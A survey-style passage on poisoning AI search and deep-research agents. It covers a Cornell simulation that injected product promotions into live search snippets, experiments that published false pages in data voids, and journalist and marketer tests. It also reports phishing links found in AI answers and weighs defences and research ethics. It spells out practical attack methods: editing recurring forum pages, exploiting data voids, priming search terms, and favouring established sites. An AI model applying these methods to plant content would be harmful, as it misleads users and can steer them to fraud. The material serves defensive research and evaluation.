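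A provider can also switch search suppliers or change its rules on sources without announcing it. No audit described here isolates such a change, but the two political studies show how hard it would be to recognise. Both used the same dated version of Claude Sonnet 4, yet its medium-barrier share in the US rose by 27 points between September 2025 and May 2026. New model weights can't explain the rise, but the questions had changed and the search service may have changed too. To separate these causes, an auditor would have to keep the questions and site labels fixed, repeat each question many times, and rerun the whole set at regular intervals.

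## A simulation of altered user posts in live search results

Audits measure how often AI search systems cite pages that outsiders can write on, but not what the systems would do if someone added a falsehood to one of those pages. In a May 2026 paper, Zhang and two colleagues at Cornell Tech tested this without posting anything online. They ran deep-research agents on live web searches and put a program between each agent and the search service. When a search returned a page the researchers had picked in advance, the program added a short promotion for an invented product or business before passing the text on. The agent therefore received the altered text only if the search engine returned the page, whereas in most earlier experiments the researchers supplied the page themselves.

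The attack experiments tested three open-source systems. STORM researches a question from three simulated perspectives, Co-STORM stages a discussion among several AI agents, and OmniThink builds a tree of related ideas as it searches. All three received Google results through the same commercial service and used GPT-4o-mini, a small model OpenAI released in 2024.

### Sources in the unaltered runs

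Zhang and colleagues first ran 176 questions through each system with nothing altered. The questions covered 11 topics, including cancelling a subscription, choosing antivirus software and finding a restaurant. The researchers drew them from a set of 4,334 questions on subjects chosen because search results were likely to include user-generated content and a false answer could do harm. The results are therefore a poor guide to questions of plain fact, where authoritative sources dominate.

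Eight large platforms, including Wikipedia, counted as user-generated content (UGC). They supplied 16.7% of the URLs that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. One discussion forum accounted for 54–71% of this content, depending on the system. The systems did little to filter out UGC after retrieval, since it made up 17–19% of the sources cited in their reports.

The researchers put the same questions to two commercial agents but could see only the agents' citations. UGC made up 12.1% of the citations from Gemini Deep Research (623 of 5,157) and 0.4% of those from OpenAI's agent (3 of 748), a gap too large to be due to chance. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025) describes a similar difference in a small test that asked for research papers. ChatGPT cited only research articles, while Gemini added five to ten blogs, tutorials and similar pages per run,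 although the prompt had ruled them out.

The 0.4% may not hold for other versions of OpenAI's agent. That agent cited only 4.2 pages per question in the Cornell data, while Gemini's cited 29.3. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports 41.2 for OpenAI's agent and 113.1 for Gemini's. An agent that cites ten times as many pages may draw on other kinds of sites. Even in the Cornell data, OpenAI's agent may have read more UGC than it cited.

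### Recurrence

An edit to a forum page matters more if the page comes back for many questions. Zhang and colleagues call a page recurring if an agent retrieves it for at least two questions in the same topic. If a topic has N questions and the agent retrieves page u for n(u) of them, the share

r(u) = n(u) / N

estimates how often text on that page would reach the agent when someone asks about the topic. Recurrence is thus a measure of exposure, taken before anyone has altered anything.

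STORM retrieved recurring pages of user-generated content in all 11 topics, and Co-STORM and OmniThink each did so in ten. STORM had 163 such pages in total, Co-STORM had 54, and OmniThink had 40. STORM retrieved one of these pages for 16 questions, 48% of the questions in its topic.

The same pages return for differently worded questions partly because people who ask how to cancel a service want much the same thing however they phrase it. A long, popular discussion touches on many versions of the problem, so it matches many phrasings, and Zhang and colleagues argue that search engines favour such first-person material. The agents add to this by turning each question into several searches. If each search has a chance p of returning a page, and the searches are independent, the chance that at least one of k searches returns it is

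1 − (1 − p)^k.

With invented values of p = 0.1 and k = 9, the chance that the page appears at least once in a run is 61%. The true figure would be lower because searches on the same question resemble each other. But a page that rarely appears in any one search can still appear in most runs.

Systems that share a search engine also share some of these pages. Of the 181 pages that recurred in STORM or Co-STORM, 37 recurred in both, so one edit could affect more than one system.

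*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, explains why this matters to an attacker. An attacker who publishes a new page does not know what users will ask or how the agent will rephrase their questions, so the page may never appear in the agent's search results. Editing a page that agents already retrieve avoids most of that difficulty.

The topics in the Cornell study are narrow, though. Seven of the 11 consist of one original question and ten rewordings of it produced by an AI model. The other four combine two or three such groups. The results show that pages recur across rewordings of a question, which is a weaker finding than recurrence across everything people ask about a subject.

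Another agent's reports had few cited pages in common, but a few pages could still have recurred in every report. *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System* (2026) ran the same prompt ten times on one commercial agent and compared the pages it cited. The median Jaccard similarity between two runs, which is the number of pages they share divided by the number of distinct pages cited across both, was just over 0.01. Two reports that each cite 50 pages and share one have a similarity of 1/99, or about 0.01, and that one page could be in all ten reports. The test also covered subjects such as geopolitical actors and AI models, where consumer forums probably matter less.

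The two commercial agents in the Cornell data differ in how often they reuse UGC pages across questions, in the same direction as their citation shares. Gemini cited 102 UGC pages for more than one question in a topic, including one video for 19 questions. OpenAI's agent cited no UGC page for more than one question in a topic.

### Exposure and effect

In the main attack test, the agents saw only snippets of about 25 words. The program added about 13 words of promotion to the end of the chosen page's snippet. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether the altered snippet reached the agent (exposure) and whether the finished report named the invented item (mention).

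With Co-STORM, exposure occurred in 60.6% of runs. Among those runs, 50.6% of the reports mentioned the item. The overall rate is the product of the two:

0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or 30.7%.

The table gives the same percentages for each system, along with results for two variations. In one, the researchers altered up to three pages per question instead of one. In the other, the agents received full pages.

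| System | Test | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | Snippet, one page | 60.6 | 50.6 | 30.7 |
| Co-STORM | Snippet, three pages | 66.1 | 61.9 | 40.9 |
| Co-STORM | Full text, three pages | 35.7 | 52.5 | 18.8 |
| STORM | Snippet, one page | 76.2 | 48.6 | 37.1 |
| STORM | Snippet, three pages | 87.5 | 52.4 | 45.8 |
| STORM | Full text, three pages | 75.6 | 40.6 | 30.7 |
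| OmniThink | Snippet, one page | 57.4 | 37.8 | 21.7 |
| OmniThink | Snippet, three pages | 78.7 | 41.7 | 32.8 |
| OmniThink | Full text, three pages | 61.7 | 29.7 | 18.3 |

In an interview for Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*, one of the researchers put the success rate at 20–40%, which is close to the overall rates for one altered page. The paper's introduction highlights rates of 38–51%, which cover only the cases where the search engine returned the altered page.

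Design differences explain some of the gap between systems. Co-STORM adds every retrieved snippet to its store of findings, so it cited the altered page in every exposed run. OmniThink keeps only the three pieces of text closest to each section of the planned report, which leaves out some of the planted text.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that exposure limits the attack more than persuasion does. This is true of citations in Co-STORM, but the mention rates suggest that persuasion was the greater limit in all three systems. If exposure were certain, Co-STORM's overall mention rate would rise from 30.7% to 50.6%. If instead every exposed report mentioned the item, the rate would rise to 60.6%.

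Greater exposure did not always produce more mentions. When the researchers altered every retrieved page from a single online community, OmniThink's exposure rose from 57% to 86%, but its overall mention rate fell from 22% to 20%.

The overall rates may be too high because the calculation seems to leave out about 49 of the 176 questions. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many runs the percentages cover, but Co-STORM's figures are consistent with 39 mentions in 77 exposed runs, out of 127 runs in total. If the missing questions had no recurring page to alter, the mention rate across all 176 would be 22%.

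It is also unclear how the researchers chose which pages to alter. Their method section says they altered one page per topic, but their results section says they chose the most frequent recurring page for each question. The second description fits the data better. STORM's percentages imply 20 exposed runs in one topic and 23 in another, although no page appeared for more than 16 questions in the unaltered runs. If the second description is correct, an attacker who could edit only one page per topic would reach fewer people than the table suggests.

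### Full pages

The snippet test makes a generous assumption by putting the planted sentence straight into the snippet, where a real search engine might never have shown it. Zhang and colleagues' full-page test avoids this problem and is closer to how agents with their own crawlers work.

The test used complete threads from an archive of one forum, with about 130 words added at the end of each. A typical thread had about 1,000 words, and the planted text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agent retrieved. The end of a thread is a poor position for an attacker, because some systems cut long pages short. Even so, the invented item appeared in 30–53% of the reports from exposed runs.

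The researchers describe the full-page result as close to the snippet result for Co-STORM and modestly lower for the other two systems. But their comparison uses three targets for full pages and only one for snippets. With three targets in both tests, the conditional rate was 9 to 12 percentage points lower for full pages in every system. The planted text was also ten times longer in the full-page test, so the comparison can't show how much the surrounding discussion weakens the effect of a text of fixed length.

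Co-STORM's overall rate fell from 40.9% to 18.8%, mostly because exposure dropped from 66% to 36%. Zhang and colleagues don't explain this drop. One possible reason is that they could obtain full text from only one forum, which may have left fewer pages to alter. Some samples were also smaller. For example, OmniThink's 18.3% is consistent with 11 out of 60 reports.

### Variation by topic

Exposure depended on how much people discuss a subject on the platforms. It was high for dating apps, restaurants and service cancellations. For weight-loss supplements, where the agents found almost no recurring user-generated content, the altered text never reached any of the three systems.

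The mention rate among exposed runs also varied by topic. With Co-STORM and one altered snippet, it ranged from 14% for a comparison of two vacuum cleaners to 89% for brunch restaurants. These percentages come from very few runs, probably one mention in seven runs and eight in nine. But an invented roadside-assistance service had a high mention rate in all three systems (45–100%), and an invented cryptocurrency had a low one (0–30%).

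Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model is more cautious about unknown names when giving financial advice. In the experiments with frozen search results, invented restaurants also succeeded far more often than invented phones, so the subject probably matters for other models too. In the vacuum-cleaner comparison, the question may have helped keep a third product out of the answer, because the user asked which of two named products was better.

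A later test used 460 questions about supplements and drugs that people take hoping to live longer or recover faster. Most of these substances have little formal evidence behind them. The questions came from real forum posts in which someone was deciding whether or how to take something. A language model rewrote each post as a single question.

The altered text reached the agent in 21.5% of runs, and 10% of reports mentioned the promoted item. This implies a mention rate of about 47% among exposed runs, close to the rates in the main test, so the lower overall rate came almost entirely from lower exposure. The searches may have spread over more pages because each question concerned a particular compound and a particular person's circumstances.

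### Blocking, screening and comparing reports

Zhang and colleagues considered defences at three points in the pipeline and concluded that none stops the attack without making the reports worse, though the evidence for this varies.

The simplest defence is to block user-generated content. The researchers removed all eight platforms from Co-STORM's search results and reran the 176 questions without any planted text. The average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average number of citations per report fell from 14.9 to 12.9. An AI judge scored the reports from 1 to 5 for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and the average score fell from 4.30 to 4.26. A measure of source diversity fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

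Zhang and colleagues call this effect negligible, yet elsewhere in the paper they state that blocking degrades the output. They argue that the measures are insensitive because the score mainly reflects how well the model writes and does not capture the loss of first-hand experience with a product or a restaurant.

They may be right about the measures. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 language models as research agents and found that their links usually worked and led to relevant pages even when the factual claims were wrong. As the agents searched more deeply, factual accuracy fell while link validity and relevance stayed stable. A score that checks only such surface features could easily miss damage from blocking. But the result also weakens the assumption that a report with fewer sources must be worse.

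AI judges also tend to score generously. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), an AI judge gave 30 reports an average of 4.48, while doctoral students gave them 4.04. The risk for the Cornell comparison is that the judge fails to notice what is missing. Generous scoring alone would not distort the comparison, since it would raise both scores.

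An average can also hide a loss in a few topics. The two restaurant topics contain 22 of the 176 questions. If blocking lowered their scores by 0.32 points and changed nothing else, the overall average would fall by exactly 0.04. Zhang and colleagues report no scores by topic, so their data can't rule this out. Their data also don't support the claim that blocking makes reports worse. If the measure is insensitive, the small change doesn't show whether blocking does harm. To find out, people would have to compare reports with and without UGC, topic by topic, on questions where personal experience matters.

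Blocking these platforms would have stopped the attack as tested, because every altered page was on one of them. An attacker could switch to a small forum or a personal blog, which is not on the list and where injecting content is also easy.

Another option is to screen each retrieved text before the agent uses it. Zhang and colleagues estimate that screening with a language model would increase model calls by 7–11% if it covered only the UGC, and by 33–61% if it covered every page. They call such screening prohibitively expensive, although the increase for UGC alone is small. They did not test how well it would work.

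The researchers tested fluency-based detection, which uses a language model to measure how predictable a text is. It can catch some older attacks, whose computer-optimised text reads like gibberish. They used three methods to compare 300 altered snippets with 300 genuine ones of similar length. They report the AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random altered snippet above a random genuine one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

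The best detection method scored 0.675, and only when it treated smoother text as suspicious. A standard filter, which removes clumsy text, would have discarded more genuine posts than planted ones. The scoring models were from the GPT-2 family, which dates from 2019, so newer detectors might do better. However, a filter that flags fluent writing would still penalise members who write well.

The last defence looks for signs of manipulation in the finished report. Zhang and colleagues compared each successfully poisoned report with a clean report on the same question and found that the poisoned reports did not stand out. The average similarity was 0.86–0.89, depending on the system, while clean reports on different questions within the same topic had a similarity of 0.72–0.80.

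The comparison is biased toward that result, because two reports on the same question should resemble each other more than reports on different questions. The similarity between two clean runs of the same question would be a fairer benchmark. The conclusion probably holds anyway, because one added recommendation changes little in a report of several hundred words.

### Commercial systems and moderation

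Zhang and colleagues could not run the attack on OpenAI's or Google's agents, because those companies' servers do the searching and the researchers had no way to alter the results in transit. They would have had to post false text on the live web, which they considered unethical. They suggest that Gemini may be as vulnerable as the open systems because it cites so much user-generated content. This shows only that Gemini is exposed to such content, and a model that often reads a forum may still reject a claim it finds there. *Security of Deep Research Agents* also notes that the study only analysed sources for the commercial agents. However, the survey cites an earlier study in which forum posts led commercial agents to malicious websites.

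The study's use of GPT-4o-mini is another reason for caution. The model was old when the study appeared, and attack success rates among newer models ranged from 0% to 74% in the experiments with fixed search results. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the planted text, and a model might accept its own style more readily than a person's. More capable models could be harder to mislead, but the study can't show by how much. *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning* (2026) introduces a benchmark that examines how an agent questions planted content before recommending anything, which counting mentions does not measure.

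The simulation also leaves out moderation and indexing. The planted text appeared in the results at once and stayed there, whereas a real post would have to stay up until a search engine revisited the page. If moderators removed half of such posts first, Co-STORM's 30.7% would fall to about 15%. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many posts would stay up that long, but one of them said in 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that moderators would struggle to tell a planted recommendation from a member's real opinion.

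Soon after the study appeared, forum moderators reported similar attempts. According to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*, a health forum's moderators banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy because sellers were posting material for AI systems to pick up. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) dates the ban to late May and notes that older threads remain. Members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads, which gives the moderators fewer places to watch.

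In *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts*, Jacobs recounts that one moderator told reporters that detecting fake posts had become "pattern recognition". The accounts often look like those of ordinary members, and some belong to real people paid by companies to take part. The moderator also worried about punishing innocent members. In another case, a moderator deleted a thread that seemed to promote an app, but only after it had drawn a series of comments.

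These reports show that moderators suspect companies of planting text for AI systems and sometimes remove it, but they don't show that the text changed any AI answer. The platform told 404 Media that it has detected manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a person is behind them. It did not say what share of planted posts it removes or how long they stay up before removal.

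## Field experiments with pages published on the open web

A field experiment can test how search engines index and rank a new page, which the Cornell Tech simulation could not do. Researchers publish a page, give search engines time to find it, and then ask AI systems about its subject. Guerra and colleagues at New York University Abu Dhabi did this with 56 pages of invented claims, choosing subjects on which almost nothing else existed. They reported the results in October 2026.

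### Data voids

In a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society, Golebiewski and boyd described data voids, which are search terms and questions for which little or no reliable content exists. A search engine returns the best matches it has, so if no reliable source has written about a term, the results come from whoever else has published on it.

A data void is useful to an attacker only if people search for its terms. According to Guerra and colleagues, Golebiewski and boyd found that manipulators spread the phrase "crisis actors" after mass shootings so that people would look it up. Guerra and colleagues call this step priming. People who find a page through their own search may trust it more, and may forget where they first heard the phrase.

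Golebiewski and boyd identified five ways to exploit or create a void:

- **Breaking news:** people search for an event before reliable reports exist.
- **Strategic new terms:** someone coins a term and writes the only pages about it.
- **Outdated terms:** people still search for an expression that reliable writers have stopped using.
- **Fragmented concepts:** two names for the same thing lead to separate sets of pages.
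- **Problematic queries:** a loaded question rests on a premise that reliable sources have never addressed.

A reader of ordinary search results can see when only blogs and fringe forums cover a subject. Guerra and colleagues argue that an AI answer hides this by turning the same few pages into confident prose.

### The NYU Abu Dhabi experiment

Two of the researchers drafted 90 invented claims about business, health, law, politics and technology. The others checked that each claim was harmless and that little or nothing about it existed online. They kept 56 and published one page for each. One page claimed that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. Every page contained made-up names or details that the researchers could recognise in an answer.

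The researchers then asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each of the 56 claims in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. They collected all 504 answers 25 days after publication, having asked the same questions daily and waited for the results to settle. Even so, only 66–77% of the topics, depending on the system, kept the same result throughout the last five days.

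An attempt counted as a success if the answer used the page's content or linked to it. This happened in 156 attempts, or 31%. Of those answers, 144 cited the page, 5 used its content without a link, and 7 listed only the link.

False positives are unlikely, because no answer could link to these pages before they existed. The researchers also asked ChatGPT about 23 of the topics before publishing the pages. ChatGPT rejected the claim in 17 cases and related it to a real concept in the other six. Three of those six answers contained unsupported statements, so ChatGPT sometimes gave poor answers about these topics even without a planted page.

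An answer that cited the page counted as a success even if the AI system expressed doubt about the claim. Of the 149 answers that cited or used a page, 40 included some reservation about it. The other 109, or 21.6% of all 504 answers, passed on the planted material without a warning.

### Site visibility

The researchers published the pages at three levels of visibility. High-visibility pages were on a site more than six years old that search engines already crawled and other sites linked to. Medium-visibility pages were on new sites that Google had indexed. Low-visibility pages were on new sites that search engines had to find on their own. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the attempt succeeded.

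| System | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 78.3 | 14.3 | 0 |
| Sonar Pro | 51.7 | 30.2 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 38.3 | 42.9 | 0 |
| All three | 56.1 | 29.1 | 0 |

Visibility had the largest effect of the factors the researchers varied. After adjustment for the other factors, the odds of success were about five times as high on the established site as on the new sites that Google had indexed. Google indexed both sets of pages within two days, so the gap must have arisen later, when search services ranked the pages or the models chose among them.

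The overall figure of 31% therefore depends on how many pages the researchers assigned to each visibility level (20 high, 21 medium and 15 low). At the same success rates, it would have been 28% with equal numbers at each level and zero with only low-visibility pages. Because it reflects the mix of pages in the experiment, it does not estimate how often a false page on the web succeeds.

ChatGPT was an exception to the general pattern, with a slightly higher rate for the new sites than for the established one. The difference is small, and the two levels used different topics, so it may well be due to chance. But there is no sign that the established site helped an attacker with ChatGPT, whereas it helped greatly with Gemini. Gemini searches through Google, but Guerra and colleagues could not determine which search service ChatGPT uses. A site's good standing with one search engine may give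 it little advantage in another, although the experiment did not test this explanation.

The finding that no low-visibility page succeeded is also uncertain, because the test covered only 15 topics and 25 days. If each topic had an 18% chance of at least one success, all 15 would fail one time in 20. The researchers could not see whether any crawler had visited the pages, so the pages may have been missing from every index. Search engines may also find them later.

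Guerra and colleagues acknowledge that their visibility levels combine several factors, such as a site's age, its presence elsewhere on the web, and how search engines learn of its pages. The experiment can't show which of these matters. All the high-visibility pages were also on one site, so the result may partly reflect something peculiar to that site. A defender can still conclude that a page's chance of reaching an answer depends heavily on the site, and that it isn't safe to ignore new and unknown sites once a search engine has indexed them.

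### Kinds of void

Success also varied with the kind of void. The table's second column gives unadjusted success rates, calculated from the researchers' results for each topic. The last column gives the researchers' odds ratios, which compare the odds of success for each kind with the average of all five, after adjusting for visibility and the other factors. A ratio above 1 means better-than-average odds for the attacker.

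| Kind of void | Success rate | Adjusted odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking news | 48.9% | 3.57 |
| Strategic new terms | 33.3% | 1.19 |
| Outdated terms | 28.7% | 1.10 |
| Fragmented concepts | 26.9% | 0.74 |
| Problematic queries | 19.2% | 0.29 |

Only the first and last values differ reliably from the average. Guerra and colleagues suggest that search services favour recent pages about a current event, and that a question built on a conspiracy theory may make the models more cautious, but they did not test either idea. Their news events were mostly trade fairs and conferences, where few journalists would contradict an odd claim, so the result may not extend to a disaster or an election that hundreds of reporters cover.

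Individual topics differed even more than the five kinds did. On the established site, a claim about green jackets at an AI summit appeared in all nine answers, while a claim about 5G towers appeared in none. With the low-visibility pages excluded, 33 of 41 topics had at least one success in nine answers. Guerra and colleagues attribute to unexplained differences between topics about 37% of the variation that remained after adjustment. A company that tests its assistant with two or three planted claims could easily get a misleading result.

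### Page-writing features

Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of writing pages so that AI search systems are more likely to cite them. Aggarwal and colleagues, who coined the term, reported that adding citations to a page ranked fifth in the search results could increase its presence in AI answers by up to 115%. Marketing firms sell GEO advice, so it matters whether the same methods would help an attacker.

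Guerra and colleagues first looked for page features linked to retrieval on ordinary subjects. They asked ChatGPT 282 questions from a public test set and compared the relevant pages it retrieved with those it missed. Pages with accurate technical terms and pages with statistics each had roughly double the odds of being retrieved. Pages that repeated keywords heavily had about a third of the odds, and even fluently written pages had lower odds. These are correlations, so the features may simply be common on the kinds of sites that search engines rank highly.

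For the main experiment, the researchers chose five features: technical terms, statistics, citations, safety guidance and an early summary. They put all five on 46 pages and removed them from the other ten. Pages with the features had slightly lower odds of success, but the difference was well within the range of chance.

They conclude that the features did not change the odds by a factor of two, or even 1.5. However, they measured these limits from the midpoint between the two groups, so the stricter limit would still allow pages with the features to have 2.25 times the odds of pages without them.

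Even that may be too confident, because only ten topics lacked the features and success varied so much by topic. The researchers estimate that the log-odds of success (the logarithm of the odds) vary between topics with a variance of 1.9. The difference between a group of 10 topics and a group of 46 would then have a standard error of at least

√(1.9 × (1/10 + 1/46)) ≈ 0.48.

At the 95% level, this is enough to shift the comparison by a factor of about 2.6 in either direction, so the features may still have a moderate benefit. The effect of visibility is large enough to pass the same check.

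The result may also be specific to data voids, where a page has few competitors. Features that make a page look useful can help it win against similar pages, so an attacker might gain more from them on a crowded subject, as Aggarwal and colleagues' figures suggest.

### Sceptical questions and warnings

Guerra and colleagues found no reliable effect on the success rate from how a user asked or which system they used, but tone did affect how often the answers contained a warning. In the table, the warning rate covers only answers that cited or used a planted page, while the last column covers all answers.

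| Tone of question | Success | Warning | Planted material without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 31.0% | 16.0% | 25.0% |
| Excited | 33.9% | 25.5% | 24.4% |
| Sceptical | 28.0% | 40.9% | 15.5% |

Only 26.8% of the answers that cited or used a planted page carried a warning, even though the researchers counted any expression of doubt near the source as a warning. Guerra and colleagues describe scepticism as a weak protection. However, the last column shows that a sceptical question reduced the share of answers that passed on planted material without a warning by more than a third compared with a neutral one. About one answer in six still passed it on without a warning, and this protection requires users to doubt a claim that someone has just persuaded them to look up.

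Gemini's success rate was twice ChatGPT's for pages on the established site, but only a third of ChatGPT's for pages on new sites. These differences cancel out when the visibility levels are combined, so there was no overall difference between models. The researchers did not analyze combinations of model and visibility. Choosing a different model could therefore make a large difference for a particular page, but a user can't know in advance which choice is safer. Gemini gave warnings least often, in 18% of the answers that cited or used a page, compared with 31% for Sonar Pro and 33% for ChatGPT.

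The researchers tried two further versions of the neutral question. Adding a couple of phrases from the planted page, as if the user had heard more of the story, raised the success rate from 31% to 39%. Asking the system instead to prioritize newer discussions raised it to 34%. The added phrases increased the rate for all three systems, which suggests that an attacker gains by teaching people which phrases to type.

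### Questions that name the claim

Every question in the experiment already contained the planted term or the invented claim, so Guerra and colleagues assume that priming has worked and measure only what happens next. The experiment covers a parent who has heard of an invented supplement and asks whether it is safe, but not one who asks which supplements are safe. The 31% rate therefore applies only to people who already know what to ask about. Estimating how many people a false page would reach also requires knowing how many would ask about the term or claim, and the study has no data on that.

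The experiment did not cover contested subjects such as the effectiveness of vaccines, where many accurate pages would compete with the planted one. The only hint of what might happen there comes from a nonsensical claim about a nail company, which the researchers attached to the heavily covered files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. One of nine answers used the claim. A single topic can't support a general conclusion, and several claims about less covered subjects did no better.

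Guerra and colleagues explain that a proper comparison is difficult because success varies so much between topics. An experiment would need to test the same topic with and without good sources. They published only one page per claim, though, and several pages that seem to confirm one another might do better, as they did in the experiments with fixed search results.

### Tests by journalists and marketers

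Smaller tests give some idea of what happens when the question does not name the claim. In February 2026, the journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first and based the ranking on a championship that does not exist. According to the BBC's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews repeated the ranking less than 24 hours later when he asked about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists.

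The subject was still a data void, even though Germain did not have to put his own name in the question. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* notes that Google data showed a flat line for search interest in the topic. Because Germain had made up the contest, his page very probably caused the answers. The test used only one page on one subject, so it can't give a success rate.

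Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that his website does not get much traffic. The speed of his result therefore suggests that search engines can check a site often even if it has few readers. In the terms of the Abu Dhabi experiment, his site probably resembled the established site more than the undiscovered ones. The many news reports about his test now complicate any attempt to repeat it.

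In July 2026, the marketer Deana Burke ran an experiment with an invented deodorant brand. She put up a small website and one blog post, with no fake reviews or paid coverage. About three weeks after she launched the site, ChatGPT with web search named the brand first in all four answers to narrow questions about skin irritation from particular deodorant ingredients, according to *Into ChatGPT's Product Recommendations with 11 Dollars and an Hour of Work*.

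ChatGPT did not name the brand in response to 13 broader questions, such as requests for the best deodorant, or when Burke turned web search off. Claude and Gemini never named it. The result with search off suggests that ChatGPT found the brand in pages it had just retrieved, not in its training data. The broader questions show the effect of competition, because established brands have long published material online that answers them.

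The numbers are very small. According to Dataiads, a marketing company, the four answers came from only two questions. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026) overstates the result by attributing the recommendation to "ChatGPT and other LLMs". According to the two fuller accounts, Claude and Gemini never recommended the brand.

In an earlier test, described in *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, Makosiewicz (2025) invented a luxury paperweight company and spread three conflicting stories about it online. Over two months, almost every AI system he tested used some of the false information. He advises companies to publish a clear official account of themselves. He works for Ahrefs, which has a commercial interest in such findings, but the advice is still sensible for a data void, since an accurate page would give the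 model a source that contradicts the false one.

### Phishing links in AI answers

In June 2026, Netcraft, a company that sells protection against online fraud, asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity how to reach the login pages of large banks and shops. It then looked for links to real attackers' sites in the answers, and published the results in August as *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026). This is a different kind of field study because Netcraft did not publish any pages for the assistants to find.

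The 2,905 answers contained 20,706 links. About 58 of the links (0.28%) were malicious, and they appeared in about 49 answers (1.7%). Perplexity returned the most. The first link in one Copilot answer led to a fake login page for the US bank Wells Fargo.

These questions concern subjects with an obvious authoritative source, the company's own website, so Netcraft's study partly covers a case that the Abu Dhabi experiment left out. But the difference between 1.7% and 31% doesn't show how much good sources reduce an attack's chance of success. Guerra and colleagues knew that a planted page existed for every question, while Netcraft did not report how many phishing pages existed for each company or how many of those a search engine had indexed. Its low rate could mean that the systems reject most phishing pages or that there were few to find.

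Even a low rate of malicious links can cause serious harm, because a user who follows a false link to a bank may lose money immediately. The false claim that aircraft are always red would probably not harm anyone who read it. If a million people asked questions like Netcraft's and the rate held, about 17,000 would receive an answer with at least one malicious link. The number who would click on it is unknown.

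Netcraft's figures don't establish that attackers use GEO, although Netcraft presents them as evidence of it. A phishing page copies the bank's name and wording anyway, so it may match a question about the bank without any special preparation. Netcraft also cites a Fudan University study in which AI search engines filtered out 99.78% of traditional search spam, while text designed for AI retrieval doubled the rate at which manipulated content reached the answers. This suggests that wording can matter in some settings, although it didn't in the Abu Dhabi experiment. But Netcraft's summary doesn't give the rate before the doubling, so the doubled rate could still be small.

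Netcraft's 2025 research found that 34% of the sites in AI answers did not belong to the company in the question. That study tested assistants without web browsing, which often made up addresses that nobody had registered. The fall from 34% to 1.7% therefore does not measure improvement. A site that does not belong to the company may not be malicious, and an invented address is a different fault from a link to a working phishing site.

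The four main tests all used live pages, but they differ in who published the pages and in how well their results show what caused a model's answer.

| Test | Live pages | Publisher | Check on the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guerra and colleagues | 56 | Researchers | Unique invented details; 23 topics checked in ChatGPT beforehand |
| Hot-dog ranking | 1 | Journalist | The contest did not exist |
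| Invented deodorant | A small site and one post | Marketer | Web search turned off; 13 general questions |
| Netcraft | Unknown number | Real attackers | Links identified as malicious; no count of the pages available to find |

### The ethics of live publication

A false page on the open web can mislead people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. To reduce this risk, Guerra and colleagues used claims about fictional people and organisations, avoided medical advice, and rejected a health claim that promoted a made-up treatment. They did not advertise the pages and took them offline afterwards. The odd wording of the claims also gave some protection, since few people would search for it by accident.

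Some claims were riskier than others. The researchers deliberately made the Epstein topic an exception to the rule that news events should be benign. Another page presented audits of election technology as a cover for hidden vote manipulation, which resembles existing rumours. None of the three systems returned this low-visibility page, but the researchers could not have been sure of that when they published it.

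Taking the pages offline may not have removed every copy, because search indexes take time to update and an AI company's crawler may already have collected the text. The researchers turned off training on their ChatGPT conversations, but that setting does not cover the pages.

The other tests raise similar questions. Germain chose a trivial subject, and the real journalists in his ranking had given permission. Burke's page displaced real products, including one backed by clinical evidence, in answers to people with irritated skin. Health is the most delicate area. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström describes publishing papers about an invented illness, with obvious clues such as a nonexistent university in a nonexistent city. A chatbot nevertheless suggested the illness to someone who described symptoms, after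 ruling out other conditions. People who read the papers could notice the clues, but an AI system can leave them out of its answer.

Simulation avoids all of this, and it can also test harmful claims and repeat the same conditions for every model. But the gap between 56% and zero in the Abu Dhabi experiment shows how much results can depend on the steps that a simulation leaves out.

Live publication is therefore easiest to justify when researchers want to measure indexing and ranking, and when the claim would do no harm if a stranger believed it. Much of that work may not need a false claim, because researchers could publish accurate pages that contain a unique, harmless phrase and count how often the phrase or the link appears in AI answers. This would measure the effect of a site's visibility without misleading anyone, but it would not show whether a model accepts a false claim.

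Some questions cannot be studied responsibly in field experiments. Guerra and colleagues note that planting disinformation on a subject such as vaccines would raise further ethical concerns. Evidence about such subjects, where a wrong answer could do the most damage, therefore has to come from simulations and from pages that real attackers have already published.

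## Scans of the web for instructions aimed at AI systems

Researchers can search stored copies of the web for poisoned pages that other people have published. Instructions aimed at AI systems are easier to find this way than false claims, because many address the AI directly and reuse familiar wording. Two large scans appeared in the spring of 2026, both based on Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

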